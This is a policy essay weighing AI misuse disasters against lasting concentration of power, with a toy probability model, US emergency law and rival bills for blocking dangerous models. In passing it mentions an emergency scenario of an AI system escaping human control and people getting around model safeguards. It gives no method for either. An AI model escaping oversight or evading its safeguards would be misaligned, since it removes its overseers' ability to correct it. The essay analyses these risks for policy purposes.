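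## When the choice is a real trade-off and when it is not

Some technologies could force a society to choose between catastrophe and tight control, however well its government handled theft, leaks and emergencies. Bostrom makes the best-known argument for this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

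### Easy nuclear weapons

In his main example, Bostrom changes one fact about physics so that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion, without plutonium or enriched uranium, by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Almost nobody would want to, but Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million might be willing to cause mass destruction and impossible to deter. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000 people who could each destroy a city.

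Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably solve global problems that require countries to cooperate. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

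Milder remedies all have gaps. Secrecy fails if other scientists make the same discovery, controls on materials fail if the materials are already everywhere, and deterrence fails against attackers who don't care whether they get caught. Reducing the number of willing attackers helps less than one might expect, because nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would need one attacker or thousands to devastate civilization. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of willing attackers might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent.

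That leaves policing thorough enough to stop almost every plot, and a global authority that can make every country do it. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 percent of global output.

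In such a world the trade-off would be real, since less surveillance would mean more destroyed cities. But the argument requires a weapon that is easy enough to use, does enough damage, and has no affordable defence. Hacking probably does have an affordable defence. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* predicts that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers, because it makes secure code cheaper and gives even a small charity a round-the-clock security team.

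Engineered viruses come closer to posing a real trade-off. In one of Bostrom's variants, five semi-skilled people need a year to make a biological agent, but a single release could kill billions. If an open-weight model could coach such a team, and vaccines and protective equipment couldn't keep up, it would be hard to justify publishing the model. The July 2026 essay is less confident about defence in biology, and treats limits on what models will answer as a way to "buy time" for other protections.

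Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. He doesn't conclude whether mass surveillance or global government would be desirable overall. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too much on governance.

### The links inside Bostrom's example

Bostrom's story also includes both links that make the two dangers hard to separate. The US government tries to contain the discovery by banning nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. The ban fails, partly because it makes people curious. Physics students who have lost their field try to guess why, and some work out the secret and tell colleagues to impress them. Careless or disgruntled employees also let information slip, spies take it abroad, and foreign scientists discover it for themselves.

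In this scenario, attacks burn a few cities, and the public then accepts measures it would never have accepted before, including paid informants, frequent police raids and continuous digital monitoring. People suffer the attacks and then live under the surveillance as well.

Bostrom uses this link to argue for preparing early. A surveillance system would take years to build, but a new weapon might give only days of warning, so a government could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later ruler only has to switch the system on. But he argues that a well-intentioned project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism if it prevented a worse project begun in a panic.

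In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine also expect a catastrophe to bring centralization, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that people who care about liberty should be the strongest supporters of technology that prevents AI catastrophes, because it removes the reason to centralize. They would harden the world against attack and spread AI widely. They also object to the freedom tags, which they call Bostrom's proposal, although he presents them only as an illustration.

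The main disagreement is about whether good enough defences will arrive soon enough. If they do, hardening reduces both dangers and nobody needs the tags. If a black ball comes first, Drago and Laine's approach would leave the world exposed, and survivors would probably demand the surveillance anyway.

*Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts that catastrophic misuse would be much less likely if only one actor had dangerous capabilities. But that assumes one actor has already won. Before then, rivals might take bigger risks because they could lose everything. The guide says it is unclear whether concentration would reduce other AI risks overall.

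### When harms make each other worse

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) gives a more general reason to consider the dangers together. Bales argues that AI will cause several harms, that they will interact so that the total is much greater than the sum of the harm each would do alone, and that this total will be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. On this view, if cyberattacks alone would do 10 units of harm and rising inequality alone 20, the two together would do far more than 30.

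This could happen because one harm weakens a society's ability to deal with the next. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest. Repeated attacks use up money and officials' attention, much as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Wealthy people who can protect themselves have less reason to fix the problem for everyone else, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

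Bales also notes that AI could first weaken a state and then allow an authoritarian coup that makes the state powerful. In this route from misuse to lasting control, a government that can't cope loses power to someone who promises order, whereas in the usual story a capable government overreacts to an attack.

Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, and deliberately concentrates on ways things could go wrong. Harms can also offset each other. As Bales acknowledges, a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. So two dangers can interact without making each other worse, and each proposed link between them needs its own evidence.

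### A model with invented numbers

A small model can show when restricting AI involves a trade-off. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Let *m* be the chance of a misuse disaster over some period, *r* the chance that such a disaster leads to lasting control, and *c* the chance of lasting control if there is no disaster. Then:

P(control) = m × r + (1 − m) × c

The first term covers control that follows a disaster, and the second covers control that arrives without one. Suppose *r* is 50 percent throughout. Emergency powers have sometimes lasted and sometimes not, but we can't get a precise figure from that history.

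| Policy | Disaster (m) | Control without a disaster (c) | Lasting control, total | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 20% | 5% | 14% | 10% | 76% |
| Restriction | 8% | 15% | 17.8% | 4% | 78.2% |
| Restriction with better safeguards against abuse of power | 8% | 8% | 11.4% | 4% | 84.6% |
| The same, plus a 15% chance that theft causes a disaster | 21.8% | 8% | 17.2% | 10.9% | 71.9% |
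| Open release with hardening | 10% | 5% | 9.5% | 5% | 85.5% |

With open release, the chance of a disaster followed by lasting control is 0.20 × 0.5, or 10 percent, and the chance of lasting control without a disaster is 0.80 × 0.05, or 4 percent, for a total of 14 percent. Restriction lowers the chance of disaster by 12 percentage points but raises the chance of lasting control by 3.8 points, so this is a real trade-off.

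But because disasters make control more likely, restriction raises the chance of control by less than it otherwise would. If disasters had no effect on politics, the chance of control would be 5 percent with open release and 15 percent with restriction, a gap of 10 points instead of 3.8. Someone who simply weighs the two outcomes by how bad they are should then prefer open release if lasting control is more than 1.2 times as bad as a disaster. When disasters do make control more likely, lasting control has to be more than about three times as bad to justify that preference.

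Suppose courts, legislators and independent auditors closely monitor whoever holds the restricted models, and this cuts *c* from 15 to 8 percent. Restriction then does better than open release on both dangers, so there is no trade-off.

Theft can reverse this. If there is also an independent 15 percent chance that someone steals a restricted model and causes a disaster with it, the chance of avoiding every disaster is 0.92 × 0.85, or 78.2 percent. The chance of a disaster rises to 21.8 percent and the chance of control to 17.2 percent, both worse than with open release. Restriction loses its advantage on control when the chance of a disaster from theft reaches about 7 percent, and its advantage on disasters at about 13 percent. Nobody knows the real figure, but the leading companies' security in late 2026 was probably not good enough to rule out a chance this high.

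Open release can also improve. If hardening halves the chance of a disaster, open release does better than it did before on both dangers.

The table also shows why Bales's argument matters. If a disaster followed by lasting control is much worse than the two harms added together, the chance of both deserves separate attention. That chance is 10 percent with plain open release and 4 percent with plain restriction.

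### When restriction reduces the risk of control

Let 0 stand for open release and 1 for restriction. Restriction lowers the chance of lasting control when:

m₁ × r + (1 − m₁) × c₁ < m₀ × r + (1 − m₀) × c₀

Moving the terms with *r* to one side gives:

(m₀ − m₁) × r > (1 − m₁) × c₁ − (1 − m₀) × c₀

Restriction lowers the chance of lasting control by preventing disasters that would lead to it, but it also raises that chance when no disaster occurs. For plain restriction, the reduction is 0.12 × 0.5, or 6 percentage points, and the increase is 13.8 − 4, or 9.8 points, so restriction makes lasting control more likely overall. With better safeguards, the increase falls to about 3.4 points, and restriction makes lasting control less likely.

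The answer depends heavily on *r*. With these numbers, even plain restriction lowers the chance of control if *r* is above about 82 percent, and even well-supervised restriction raises it if *r* is below 28 percent. Restriction therefore helps protect liberty if governments almost always keep emergency powers. If they usually give those powers back, restriction puts liberty at greater risk, though it may still be justified to prevent a disaster.

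### What the model leaves out

The model treats all disasters as equally bad. But an attack that kills 60 people would count as major by the Belfer Center's definition, while Bostrom's threshold is 15 percent of humanity, which is more than a billion people. He describes the September 11 attacks as insignificantly small by this standard, yet they led to an authorization for war that is still in force. A disaster can therefore lead to lasting control even if it is far too small to show that the control was necessary.

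"Lasting control" also covers everything from a permanent licensing office to a dictatorship, and it doesn't distinguish between governments and companies. 80,000 Hours points out that closer government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. The people in control might also cause a disaster themselves. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) calls extreme concentration of power a crucial factor in catastrophic misuse. A restriction that stops terrorists might reduce *m* by less than it seems to if it also gives a ruler the means to harm people on a large scale.

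The effect of restriction on *m* depends on whom it delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) starts from assumptions that imply a well-resourced attacker has about a 61 percent chance of getting a comparable model some other way within a year, while ordinary defenders have about a 50 percent chance. Publishing the model would then raise the attacker's chance by 39 points and the defenders' by 50. Casual attackers have few other ways to get such a model, so publishing it would give them almost the whole capability. Restriction might therefore hinder amateurs a lot but a foreign intelligence service only a little.

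Commey compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each is best in some of them. Open weights with default safeguards are best in 44 percent of cases, early access for defenders followed by release in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These shares aren't probabilities, and they change a lot with the range of assumptions. Controlled access is best in 8 percent of cases when the ranges are narrow and 32 percent when they are wide.

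Whether restriction looks like the safe choice depends a good deal on whether the model includes its dangers. Commey's starting values also assume that controlled access carries no risk of a one-time loss from political capture or a breach of the company's systems. When Commey includes such losses, controlled access is the better choice in about 26 percent of cases at the low end of the range and 13 percent at the high end.

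The choice also recurs over time. If the same chances applied in three successive periods and nobody ever reversed lasting control, the total probability of such control would be 36 percent with open release, 44 percent with plain restriction and 30 percent with well-supervised restriction. In practice the chances would change. For example, emergency laws might already be written when a second disaster happened, and a government that had taken over the best AI would have more for thieves to steal.

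Uncertainty about *r* doesn't change the average result much. If *r* is equally likely to be 20 or 80 percent, the average chance of control is the same as at 50 percent. But the best policy may depend on which value is right. At 20 percent, well-supervised restriction leads to control slightly more often than open release (9 percent against 8). At 80 percent, it leads to control less often (about 14 percent against 20). Better evidence on when governments give up emergency powers could therefore change the decision.

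The policy might also affect *r*, because a government that already licenses AI models has the staff and legal powers to go further after an attack. If that raised *r* above about 83 percent under well-supervised restriction but left it at 50 percent under open release, restriction would lose its advantage on control.

### How each side can use the links selectively

Control can arrive with or without a disaster, so each side can cite correct figures while leaving out the part of the total that favours the other. A supporter of restriction can count only the control that follows a disaster, which gives 10 percent for open release and 4 percent for restriction. A supporter of openness can count only the control that comes without one, which gives 4 percent for open release and 13.8 percent for restriction.

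Comparing an improved version of one policy with a plain version of the other can also hide the trade-off. Well-supervised restriction has a lower chance of both disaster and control than plain open release. But compared with hardened open release, its chance of disaster is 2 points lower and its chance of control is 2 points higher, so there is still a trade-off, though a smaller one.

Hardening would help under restriction too. If it also halved the misuse risk there, well-supervised restriction would have a 4 percent chance of disaster and a 9.7 percent chance of control, compared with 10 and 9.5 percent for hardened open release. Restriction would then offer a much lower chance of disaster for a slightly higher chance of control. But adding even a 7.5 percent chance of a disaster caused by theft raises its figures to 11.2 and 12.7 percent, which makes hardened open release better on both.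 Once both policies include the obvious improvements, the choice between them depends largely on whether anyone can protect the models from theft.

People often cite published arguments without their qualifications. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to open-weight models pushes proliferation into places that are harder to see and govern. It criticizes restriction without other measures, rather than all restriction, and recommends safety tests before release as one of several layers of protection. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay about the danger of a single AI project, acknowledges that it is one-sided and that decentralized development may make high safety standards harder to maintain.

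Commercial interests encourage companies to emphasize one risk over the other. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes the choice between open and closed AI as often strategic, shaped by business models and regulatory pressure. A company that sells access to a closed model benefits when people worry about terrorists, while one that sells chips to everyone benefits from worries about monopoly, though these incentives don't make either worry false.

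Academic specialisation has a similar effect. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) notes that AI safety research tends to consider openness in terms of misuse, while AI ethics research is more concerned with power and access. It finds that the question of how much central control is justified still lacks technical answers, and recommends that the two fields work on them together.

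If governments rarely give up the powers they gain after a disaster, they may not give up the powers they gain to prevent one either. A supporter of restriction who assumes a high *r* should therefore also expect a fairly high *c*, unless there is reason to think that powers granted in calm times come with better limits. Bostrom's case for building a surveillance system early depends on that being true.

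Supporters of openness also have trouble arguing both that secrecy will fail and that it will concentrate power forever. If closed models always leak, closing them can't give anyone a permanent monopoly. Both claims can be partly true if a government steals a model and keeps it to itself, but then the theft isn't proof that restriction fails to keep the model from terrorists.

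## Measures meant to reduce both dangers

Better defences, firmer limits on power and tighter security each changed the result in the invented figures, and people have made real proposals for all three. By late 2026 governments and companies had tried some of these proposals, but few had been seriously tested.

### Defences that work whoever has the AI

To prevent disasters, Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* would first require companies that make custom DNA to identify their customers and screen each order. In 2025 this screening was voluntary and mostly looked for known pathogens, so they would add AI that estimates whether an unfamiliar sequence could cause a pandemic. If a virus spread anyway, regular wastewater tests would reveal any pathogen that was increasing quickly. Ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems would kill germs in the air, much as filters and chlorine made drinking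 water safe a century ago.

They would use AI to rewrite old software and to prove mathematically that code does what it should. They want governments to fund this work as the United States funded Operation Warp Speed, its programme to get COVID-19 vaccines into use quickly. Their model is "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. It means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves, preferably ones that don't need a central authority to run them.

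Several imperfect defences can together stop most attacks. If three independent layers each stop 80 percent of attacks, only 0.8 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three. But attackers choose where to strike. If one DNA company in five doesn't screen its orders, a careful attacker will buy from that one, and the other companies' screening won't stop them. This is a good reason to make the rules compulsory, as Drago and Laine would do with customer identification.

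Compulsory checks give the state some power, because someone has to keep a record of who bought what. Drago and Laine compare them to the rules against money laundering. That isn't entirely reassuring, since those rules affect almost everyone with a bank account, but far fewer people order DNA. Wastewater monitoring is easier to accept, because a sewer sample mixes the waste of many households and doesn't identify any of them.

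The Stimson Center argues for putting resilience first against hacking too. AI has made software flaws easier to find, but the people who repair software often couldn't keep up with reports of flaws even before that. The Stimson Center wants faster repairs and more money for them. It also suggests software that recognises intruders by their behaviour, which could catch attacks that use unreported flaws.

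Defence may still be too slow. Drago and Laine think the biggest technical risk may be old code that runs physical infrastructure and belongs to organisations with little expertise. Those organisations are also the least able to replace it. They also concede that clinical trials limit how quickly a new vaccine can reach people. Even in the autumn of 2026, attackers mostly got into systems through weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix.

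Defences take time to build, which is a reason to combine them with restrictions on access. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes both. Under this policy, the government could block dangerous models. It would also send technical help to infrastructure operators, replace their oldest software and stockpile protective equipment against pandemics.

### Emergency plans written in advance

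A government is less likely to overreact if it has already planned what to do when defences fail. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined three scenarios for the United States: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign attacker steals a powerful model's weights, and people get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each scenario, the paper considered how the government would find out, what it could do and where it was unprepared.

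In the first scenario, worried employees at the AI company don't know whom to call, so Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline whose staff would recognise an AI emergency. They also recommend a dedicated response unit and auditors stationed inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Written plans would specify which events trigger a response, and regular drills would test those plans.

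A drill could rehearse a case like the July break-in at Hugging Face, where nobody knew at first what kind of model was responsible. Practice might make officials less hasty to ban the wrong thing. This is a guess, since no government has used such a plan in an AI disaster. A plan can also make a takeover easier if it lists what officials may seize but not when they must return it.

American emergency law has this weakness. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains that the National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency by passing a resolution. The Supreme Court later held that presidents could veto such resolutions, so in practice Congress needs enough votes to override a veto. Justice Neil Gorsuch has called the result "a one-way ratchet". The act also doesn't define an emergency or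 provide for court review.

Leicht proposes passing a law before the next crisis. Leicht argues that laws Congress writes late or in reaction to events often give the executive more power, citing the Patriot Act. A modest law now might also make officials hesitate before acting alone.

### Two bills for blocking a dangerous model

Leicht prefers the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) describes the draft's test for blocking a model, and *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) gives the length of a block. Much of the rest comes from *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its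 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| What must be imminent | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| How long a block lasts | Up to 45 days provisionally, then 90 days at a time | 45 days |
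| How judges treat the department's view | They overturn a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | They decide "without deference" |
| Who approves outside evaluators | The Commerce Department | The evaluators themselves |

The FRONTIER Act has many of the limits that the National Emergencies Act lacks. The secretary must tell Congress about an order within three days and state what would end it. Keeping a model blocked for a full year would take a provisional order, a final order and three renewals, and each renewal requires a new written finding based on current facts. But the secretary makes those findings, and Congress doesn't vote on them. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, by contrast, was set to lapse unless a majority in Congress voted to keep it. Courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaces it.

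The bill would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the government, including the president, to restrict a developer because of an imminent catastrophe. That might have prevented the sudden export directive against Fable 5. However, an official could still use export controls by citing another reason, such as competition with China.

Anthropic's draft would have made the June directive much harder to justify. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge that a disputed workaround, whose results weaker models could reproduce, might soon kill 50 people. That requirement would protect companies from a government that uses safety rules to punish those it dislikes.

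Critics think the draft protects companies too much. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out, in Hashim's account, that it directs the judge to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it available. The draft would also stop states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thinks it would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than under existing law. In June, Anthropic had asked for government powers that went beyond existing law.

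According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal lobbying, said the draft turned the June proposals into legal language and left out some things the company eventually wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not satisfied, arguing that the omissions mattered because congressional offices would treat the draft as Anthropic's opening request.

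The critics have the better argument about timing, because a judge may need weeks to hear a case and a hacking model can do a lot of damage in that time. Congress could let the secretary issue an order that takes effect immediately but lasts only a few days unless a judge approves it, without deferring to the secretary. This would preserve most of the speed and most of the protection.

Neither bill deals well with open-weight models. Blocking an open model would be fully effective only before release, when the imminent catastrophe that both bills require is hardest to prove. An order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people knowingly working with them, so it probably wouldn't reach a stranger who had already downloaded a copy. The bill's limits on the president also apply only to restrictions on developers,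 so after a disaster with an open model, the bill wouldn't stop a government from restricting the people who use such models.

Size thresholds could also exclude dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act covers models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and lets officials raise that figure but not lower it. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, the law won't cover them. Anthropic's draft sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

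Neither bill had become law by early December. In September, the FRONTIER Act was in House committees and had sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan.

### Who does the testing

Both bills rely on outside evaluators, partly to keep knowledge about dangerous models from becoming concentrated in the intelligence agencies. Leicht worries that once officials classify important information, those agencies can claim that only they understand the problem, and nobody else can check that claim. If independent experts could test models better than the NSA does, the agency would have a weaker case for deciding alone which models are dangerous.

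Evaluators could also keep the rules current. King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, likes the FRONTIER Act because it licenses organisations to judge companies' safety plans instead of writing technical standards into law. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects these evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

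Licensing solves that problem but lets one government office choose who may evaluate. The office could favour friendly firms or revoke the licence of one that found something embarrassing. The FRONTIER Act also exempts evaluators' reports to the government from freedom-of-information requests. A similar request exposed the hidden infection at Texas A&M University. Some details need to stay secret, because a report on how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers, but a blanket exemption also hides the evaluators' mistakes.

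Companies that had tried outside evaluation by late 2026 had mostly done so voluntarily, as OpenAI did after the July break-in. It was not yet clear whether the audits promised under the September accord could change a company's plans. Under the FRONTIER Act, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed evaluator, which would probably exclude many smaller developers of open-weight models.

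### Protecting several companies at once

A security standard that applied to every company would keep careful companies from falling behind less careful ones, and unlike a merger, it would leave several companies competing. Forethought thinks the US government has good reason to provide or require strong security, because the government wants to keep model weights from China. Research could also make protection cheaper for everyone. Forethought's researchers see no reason in principle why several projects couldn't be safe, but add that they aren't security experts.

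Such a standard might follow Anthropic's June proposals, under which each developer would protect its whole working environment against insiders as well as hackers, test its own defences and give an agency the details on request. Each developer would also have a channel for reporting distillation attempts. Wasil and colleagues say the protections should be in place before a company builds a sufficiently dangerous model, because a government can do much less after the weights have leaked.

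A common security standard might lead every company to use the same products, and a thief who found one flaw could then steal every company's model. But when the models are similar, the first theft does most of the harm, so shared defences can still be worth having.

Voluntary progress has been slow, as the December reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic showed. But if security were mandatory, a small company might not be able to afford it, and an agency that inspected every developer's defences would hold information that thieves badly want.

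Forethought also suggests making the leading project sell its competitors the weights of older models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. This would limit the project's lead and give rivals less reason to copy it. But it would also put the same weights in more buildings, each of which would need guarding.

### Vetted access and tiered release

Some people copy a closed model only because they can't use it, as one EleutherAI volunteer did while waiting for access to GPT-3. Forethought also suggests selling cheap access to nearly the best models, which would satisfy many of these people, but not those who want to study the weights or a government that fears the US will cut it off. Wider access would also give distillers more answers to train their own models on.

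Anthropic tried vetted access with Mythos. Defenders got an early start, but a few uninvited users got in on the first day.

The company that controls access can also control what users see. According to the Stimson Center, Fable 5 at first sent risky questions to an older, weaker model. It showed users a notice of the switch, but not when its filters flagged possible distillation. AI researchers protested, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the release.

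*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of access, based on tested risk, for models whose developers want to share the weights. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was useful to science, only researchers could download it, and they would need approval, as they now do for sensitive medical data from UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a closed environment where they could run the model without obtaining its weights. Government safety institutes would help set the thresholds, with advice from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

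In 2023, Meta let only approved applicants download LLaMA, and the weights leaked within a week. The risk of a leak rises with the number of recipients. If each recipient independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the model, the chance of a leak is about 5 percent with 50 recipients and about 63 percent with 1,000. Sandboxes are safer because users never have a copy of the weights to leak, but users can't modify the model as freely.

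Tiers also fail if developers don't all use the same ones. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons. Around the same time, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general tests. Those tests didn't measure the weapons risk, and there was no common test that did. The US framework of August 2026 excluded open models, so it didn't provide one for them either.

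If governments agree on tests, the people who run the tests will decide what everyone else may download. *Beyond the Binary* suggests that safety institutes could work with intelligence agencies and use classified data, then publish guidance that doesn't reveal dangerous details. A developer who disagreed with a result might be unable to challenge it. An independent panel with security clearance could hear appeals, but the public would still have to trust its judgement.

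Better safeguards could let developers release more models in the open tiers. Researchers are trying to remove dangerous knowledge from models, or to encrypt their weights so that only authorised people can modify them, but these methods are at an early stage. *Beyond the Binary* accepts that some future models may be too dangerous to release at any tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.
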